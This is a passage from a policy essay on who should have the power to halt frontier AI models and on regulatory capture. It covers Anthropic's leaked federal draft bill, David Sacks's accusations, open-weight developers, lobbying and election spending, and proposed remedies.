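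Supporters of presidential control argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters can remove, while nobody votes for commissioners. This argument is especially strong for AI, because a commission that could stop the country's most valuable industry, or allow a technology that might kill everyone, would hold more power than most elected officials. Supporters of an independent commission reply that voters choose a president only once every four years and on many issues, so an election is a poor check on one misused order. They also argue that a halt would achieve little if it ended with each change of government.

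Dismissals can also stop a commission from working. The labour board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's removal of one member left too few for a valid vote. Under a blocking law, a president who opposed a halt could keep every model on the market by dismissing commissioners and not replacing them. The same vacancies would stop every new model under a licensing law. A drafter could let the chair act alone in an emergency, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have allowed since the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, but that would make the chair the obvious person for a president to pressure.

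Federal judges are harder to pressure than commissioners because they serve for life and the president can't dismiss them. If commissioners can't be made independent, requiring a judge's approval for any long halt does more to protect a critic, though it doesn't make a reluctant president seek a halt.

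## When regulation serves the regulated: capture

Regulatory capture requires a company to steer the law towards its own interest and away from the public's, so a president's misuse of power against a critic is not in itself capture. In the AI debate, people often allege capture when their only evidence is that a company liked a bill.

### What capture is not

Lobbying, or trying to persuade legislators or officials, is legal and often useful, since a developer knows more about its training runs than any legislator does. A company and the public may also want the same thing. For example, a developer that has spent heavily on protecting its models' weights may support a law that makes its rivals do so too. The law would help the company and also make theft of weights less likely.

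Suppose a legislature is considering a 75-day waiting period. A company that argues for a shorter wait and loses has only lobbied. If it supports the wait because it fears its rivals will rush, and the wait does make people safer, its interests match the public's. If it persuades a committee to cut the wait to five days, a period its own engineers consider useless, it has captured the policy.

### How companies gain influence over regulation

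The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. Each company has much more at stake in a rule than any one customer. If a rule raises the price of AI by $10 a year for 100 million customers and five companies share the proceeds equally, each company gains $200 million a year. Each could sensibly spend millions lobbying for the rule, while a customer has little reason to spend a week fighting it to save $10.

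Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier ones, and states where trucks competed more closely with the railways tended to set lower limits. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a legislature serving the public would, so interest groups shaped the limits but did not wholly determine them.

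Frontier developers are few and rich, so they fit Stigler's theory well. Many of their opponents do too, including chipmakers and investors who would lose money if AI slowed down. The theory predicts that customers will have little influence, but it doesn't predict which companies will win.

Companies also gain influence when the regulator depends on them for information. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied the American rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the regulator published a draft, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. Industry didn't need to bribe or deceive officials, who heard from hardly anyone else. OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its tests with the companies would create a similar dependence. That dependence would be wide, because even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities lack agreed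 tests, according to Khan's analysis of the plan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

The movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, known as the revolving door, could make officials lenient towards future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had, if anything, enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps because being tough can demonstrate their skill to those employers.

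People who advise legislators also move to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose 2025 report informed California's SB 53, and he is joining Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. The move shows how few people have this expertise, but it doesn't show that the report favoured the company.

Companies can benefit from other people's moral campaigns. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because legal sellers had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

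The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in 2023, casting people who fear AI as the Baptists and the chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. A law that fits this comparison may still be good, because the Baptists may have been right about drink. The comparison is more useful for choosing between versions of a law. In 1977, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, which led regulators to require smoke-cleaning equipment at new coal power plants, even those burning cleaner western coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, while producers of dirtier eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. A plain limit on emissions could have satisfied the environmentalists without protecting eastern coal.

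### What an accuser has to prove

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They say anyone who alleges capture must explain what the public interest requires and why, show that the industry intended and worked for something contrary to it, and show that policy shifted towards the industry as a result.

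The standard is hard to meet because companies seldom record an intent to harm the public. But without it, every law that a company supports or defeats looks like capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes a law less useful but still better than nothing. The remedy for weak capture is to improve the law, while strong capture may justify repealing it.

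### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim describe these terms:

| Part of the draft | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger for stopping a model | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control |
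| Who can stop it | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions; no other agency or official may suspend a model |
| How the court decides | "Without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and after considering the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public |
| Evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result; must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
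| Agency standards | The department may not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| State laws | Overrides some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk; leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone |

The word "imminent" is more unusual than the numbers in the trigger. FRONTIER's July text used the same numbers but required only a "foreseeable and material" risk. Suppose testers find that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, but nobody seems to be trying to make one. The risk is material, but a judge might well decide it isn't imminent.

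Under the draft, the judge would decide afresh whether the model was dangerous, instead of asking only whether the department had acted rationally. The department would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had reported. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 27's sponsors, objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it running. He thought the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law.

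The preemption clause makes the ban on agency standards matter more, because without state laws to fall back on, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". Hashim also found improvements over FRONTIER, including good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

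Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as a company long known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. A spokesperson at first said the draft bill included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a longer defence. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

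Cimino said the draft translated the company's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out newer ideas, such as pacing. He argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the court route to the emergency procedure for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that even the workplace procedure lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the government to "take it down first" and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

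Cimino also pointed out that the numbers in the trigger came from California law. They did, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and report. Numbers that work well for that purpose may be too high for deciding when to stop a model. The July break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have caused anything close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that a much worse incident was imminent.

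Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that the blocking procedure would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That seems to conflict with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, unless the draft contains an exception.

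On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the draft language and that he had not read it himself. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document. He called the preemption language too broad, but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

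### Whether the draft meets the standard

The leaked draft fell short of what Anthropic itself had said the public needed. In June the company said that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own framework (Quartz, 2026). That framework included a yearly agency review of which developers the law covers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also wrote that "regulators should have the ability to update rules as needed". The leaked draft overrode state laws and did not let the department set any standards.

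The court route is harder to condemn on public interest grounds, because the public also needs protection from officials who invent dangers. The government's treatment of Anthropic in March had given the company reason to worry about such officials. But that worry doesn't explain why states should lose their powers, or why the court should consider only one kind of harm.

The evidence of intent is mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observed in June that the company was preparing to go public while fighting the Pentagon in court, so it had reasons to want predictable rules and a weak executive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more afraid of what the government might do to it than of the government being unable to restrain everyone. But a company can protect itself without wanting the public to be less safe, and the extra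 duties on security and automated research would have placed some burden on Anthropic. Amodei's account suggests carelessness, but it would excuse him more than the company, whose staff wrote the draft and gave it to legislators.

The draft didn't visibly shift policy. Congress didn't adopt it, Anthropic promised to change it, and all three of the serious bills in December left stronger state laws in force. Mowshowitz feared that the draft could make weak terms seem reasonable, but the bills that followed were stronger. On the public evidence, the draft was at most a failed attempt at capture. If Congress had enacted it unchanged, its combination of preemption and fixed standards would have been a good candidate for actual capture.

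### David Sacks and the pacing plans

David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs the president's science advisory council, makes the opposite accusation, that companies use safety to get laws that help them. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should stop pretending they needed an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability. He also warned, EconoTimes reported, that safeguards weigh more heavily on small companies and independent developers. Together, these points make a serious argument that the leading companies support a law that would burden their rivals more, and that they could get the safety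 they say they want without it.

Companies' support for a law is weak evidence that it is capture, because competition can make each of them want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. In this invented example, a higher number is a better result for a company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives each company one more point whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A law that binds both solves this problem without either company wanting to harm anyone else.

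This reply is incomplete, because two airlines that want to raise fares face the same table. Passengers lose when airlines stop competing on price, but the public gains when AI developers stop competing on speed, if that speed is dangerous. Much of the dispute about capture is therefore about risk. Sacks doubts that the speed is dangerous, and told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

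Whether pacing would burden rivals more than incumbents depends on the rivals' size. Most start-ups and hobbyists would pay nothing, because they fall below the size thresholds in Anthropic's framework. A challenger just above the thresholds would bear the highest cost relative to its budget. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 5% of a $1 billion research budget but 0.25% of a $20 billion one.

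A common speed limit could also preserve the current ranking of AI companies, which would benefit whoever is ahead. But the leader can also lose its lead, because a smaller company below the law's threshold could keep working at full speed. A legislator worried about entrenchment could phase in the duties for new entrants, except any duty to stop a clearly dangerous model.

Without a new law, each AI company can legally delay its own models, as Anthropic has done for short periods. A joint slowdown is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the premise that competition itself was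 harmful.

Developers can usually share safety research and agree on testing methods, but an agreement to postpone better products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Even Sacks's encouragement wouldn't protect them, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and successful private plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions by more than federal rules required. It dropped the investigation in 2020, but other companies could reasonably take it as a warning.

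A 1969 case supports Sacks's distrust of a broad antitrust exemption. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them, and the companies settled without admitting it. AI developers with a general licence to coordinate could likewise agree to delay costly safeguards. Congress could exempt only specific agreements, such as a common waiting period, and require the government to approve and publish each one. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain government-sponsored agreements, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

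Product liability, Sacks's preferred alternative, makes companies pay for harm after it happens. It works well when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets. The EU uses liability alongside regulation. Its strict liability rules cover standalone software from 9 December, which Constantin presents as Europe reaching Sacks's conclusion, but the EU also has the AI Act.

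### Developers of open-weight models

Companies that publish their models' weights have the best case that frontier AI laws burden them more than other developers. If a law requires developers to be able to suspend their models, a company that runs its model only on its own computers can comply easily, but a company that has published its weights may be unable to comply because it can't recall them. Exempting small companies doesn't help a large open-weight developer.

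In July 2026, after the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against such limits. OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, but Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued that Anthropic opposed a formal ban while supporting restrictions that would remove much of what makes open-weight models useful.

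Anthropic would gain customers if free competing models disappeared, while Nvidia would lose some because it sells chips to the companies that run those models. Neither company's interest determines what the law should be. A published model that could help make a pathogen is harder to control than the same model behind a company's safeguards, so treating the two differently isn't necessarily favouritism.

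A drafter can reduce the suspicion of capture by writing the rule to target a specific danger. A ban on releasing any model that fails a specified biosecurity test after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards would mostly affect open-weight developers, but they could still release harmless models. A ban on publishing the weights of any frontier model would block harmless models too, and would protect closed companies from cheap competition even where it did not improve safety.

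### Who pays to influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry tried to influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems legislators discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned companies' use of their status, and seven mentioned the capture of the media.

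The counts come from only 17 experts and show which channels they thought of, not how often companies used them or how well they worked. Still, the experts worried mainly that capture would produce no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others, which contradicts the common picture of companies scheming to be regulated.

AI companies' lobbying spending also suggests a risk of capture. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, which for Anthropic was roughly four times the previous year's total. Meta reported about $26 million, but it also lobbies on social media, privacy and many other issues.

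Companies and their executives have put far more into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't donate to candidates. It opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation, and said in January that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

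These early sums come to $190 million against $20 million, or more than nine to one, though both sides continued to raise money. The two sides also don't divide neatly by company. At OpenAI, Brockman helped fund the campaign against regulation, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing.

Donations don't prove capture, since donors may sincerely believe that regulation would let China take the lead. But if $20 million in donations for safeguards raises suspicion, $190 million against strict regulation should raise at least as much.

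### Capture by preventing or weakening a law

Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens or removes regulation instead of using it to keep rivals out. Federal preemption can have this effect if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* objected that the wording was so broad that it would block even lawsuits by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

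Supporters tried again to pass preemption that November, this time by adding it to the annual defence bill. Bullock (2025) pointed out in *AI Federalism* that nobody had published the text, although legislators had to pass the bill it would be added to. That attempt also failed. Secrecy and a tight deadline help whoever already has the text, and a small company or campaign group can't object to a clause it hasn't seen.

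A more defensible version of the problem arises when a federal law does create new rules but they start late. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that preemption could block state laws immediately while the federal system took years to build, leaving a period with neither state nor federal rules. LawAI, a legal research group, praised the draft of the Great American AI Act as the best federal framework introduced by then, but recommended against passing it unless its preemption was narrowed and its federal powers were somewhat strengthened.

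Companies can also support a bill in principle while asking legislators to remove its strongest part. During the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047, Anthropic proposed "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" in a letter discussed in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what precautions they had to take. Legislators partly agreed, amending the bill so that the attorney general could not sue over negligent safety practices before harm occurred. Newsom still vetoed it.

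This comes closer to the three-part standard than the leaked federal draft, because the text changed after the company asked. But Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so fixed requirements might be the wrong ones. That was a respectable view of the public interest in 2024, and a critic would have to show that the company didn't hold it or that it was mistaken.

CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. Capture would explain this pattern, but legislators may also just be cautious, copying industry practice because they know it is possible. If several companies adopt a stricter practice, such as a 14-day wait, without difficulty and legislators still won't require it, caution becomes a poor explanation.

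### Remedies

Because capture has several causes, Wei and colleagues recommend a range of remedies, including more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter ethics rules, and better access to policymaking for groups outside the industry. Expertise probably matters most for a halt. An agency that can run its own tests can check what a company tells it about a model, and outside groups with secure access to the same evidence could challenge both the agency and the company.

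The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger form of outside access in 1991. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to sue as the regulator. In AI, the group would need security clearances and funding independent of developers. Companies might try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

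A cheaper option would be for a legislature to require companies to publish any bill text they give to its members within, say, seven days. Under such a rule, Anthropic's draft would have become public without a leak, and critics could have found the preemption clause before some congressional offices started working from the draft. In 1954 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending, so a narrow rule of this kind would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. However, companies could still avoid disclosure by giving the same advice by telephone.

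A ban on taking industry jobs soon after leaving the agency would reduce officials' incentive to please a future employer. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a two-year ban would also close off much of the job market for people with these skills, whom the government already struggles to hire. Higher pay would help with hiring, and so would limiting the ban to officials who decide cases or negotiate rules, leaving junior testers free to move.

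Congress can also make capture less rewarding. If preemption began only when an independent auditor certified that the federal regulator was working, companies would have a reason to want the regulator funded. A drafter could require the agency to review its standards every year and publish its reasons for leaving them unchanged, so that a company couldn't keep a favorable standard in place just by keeping everyone quiet about it.
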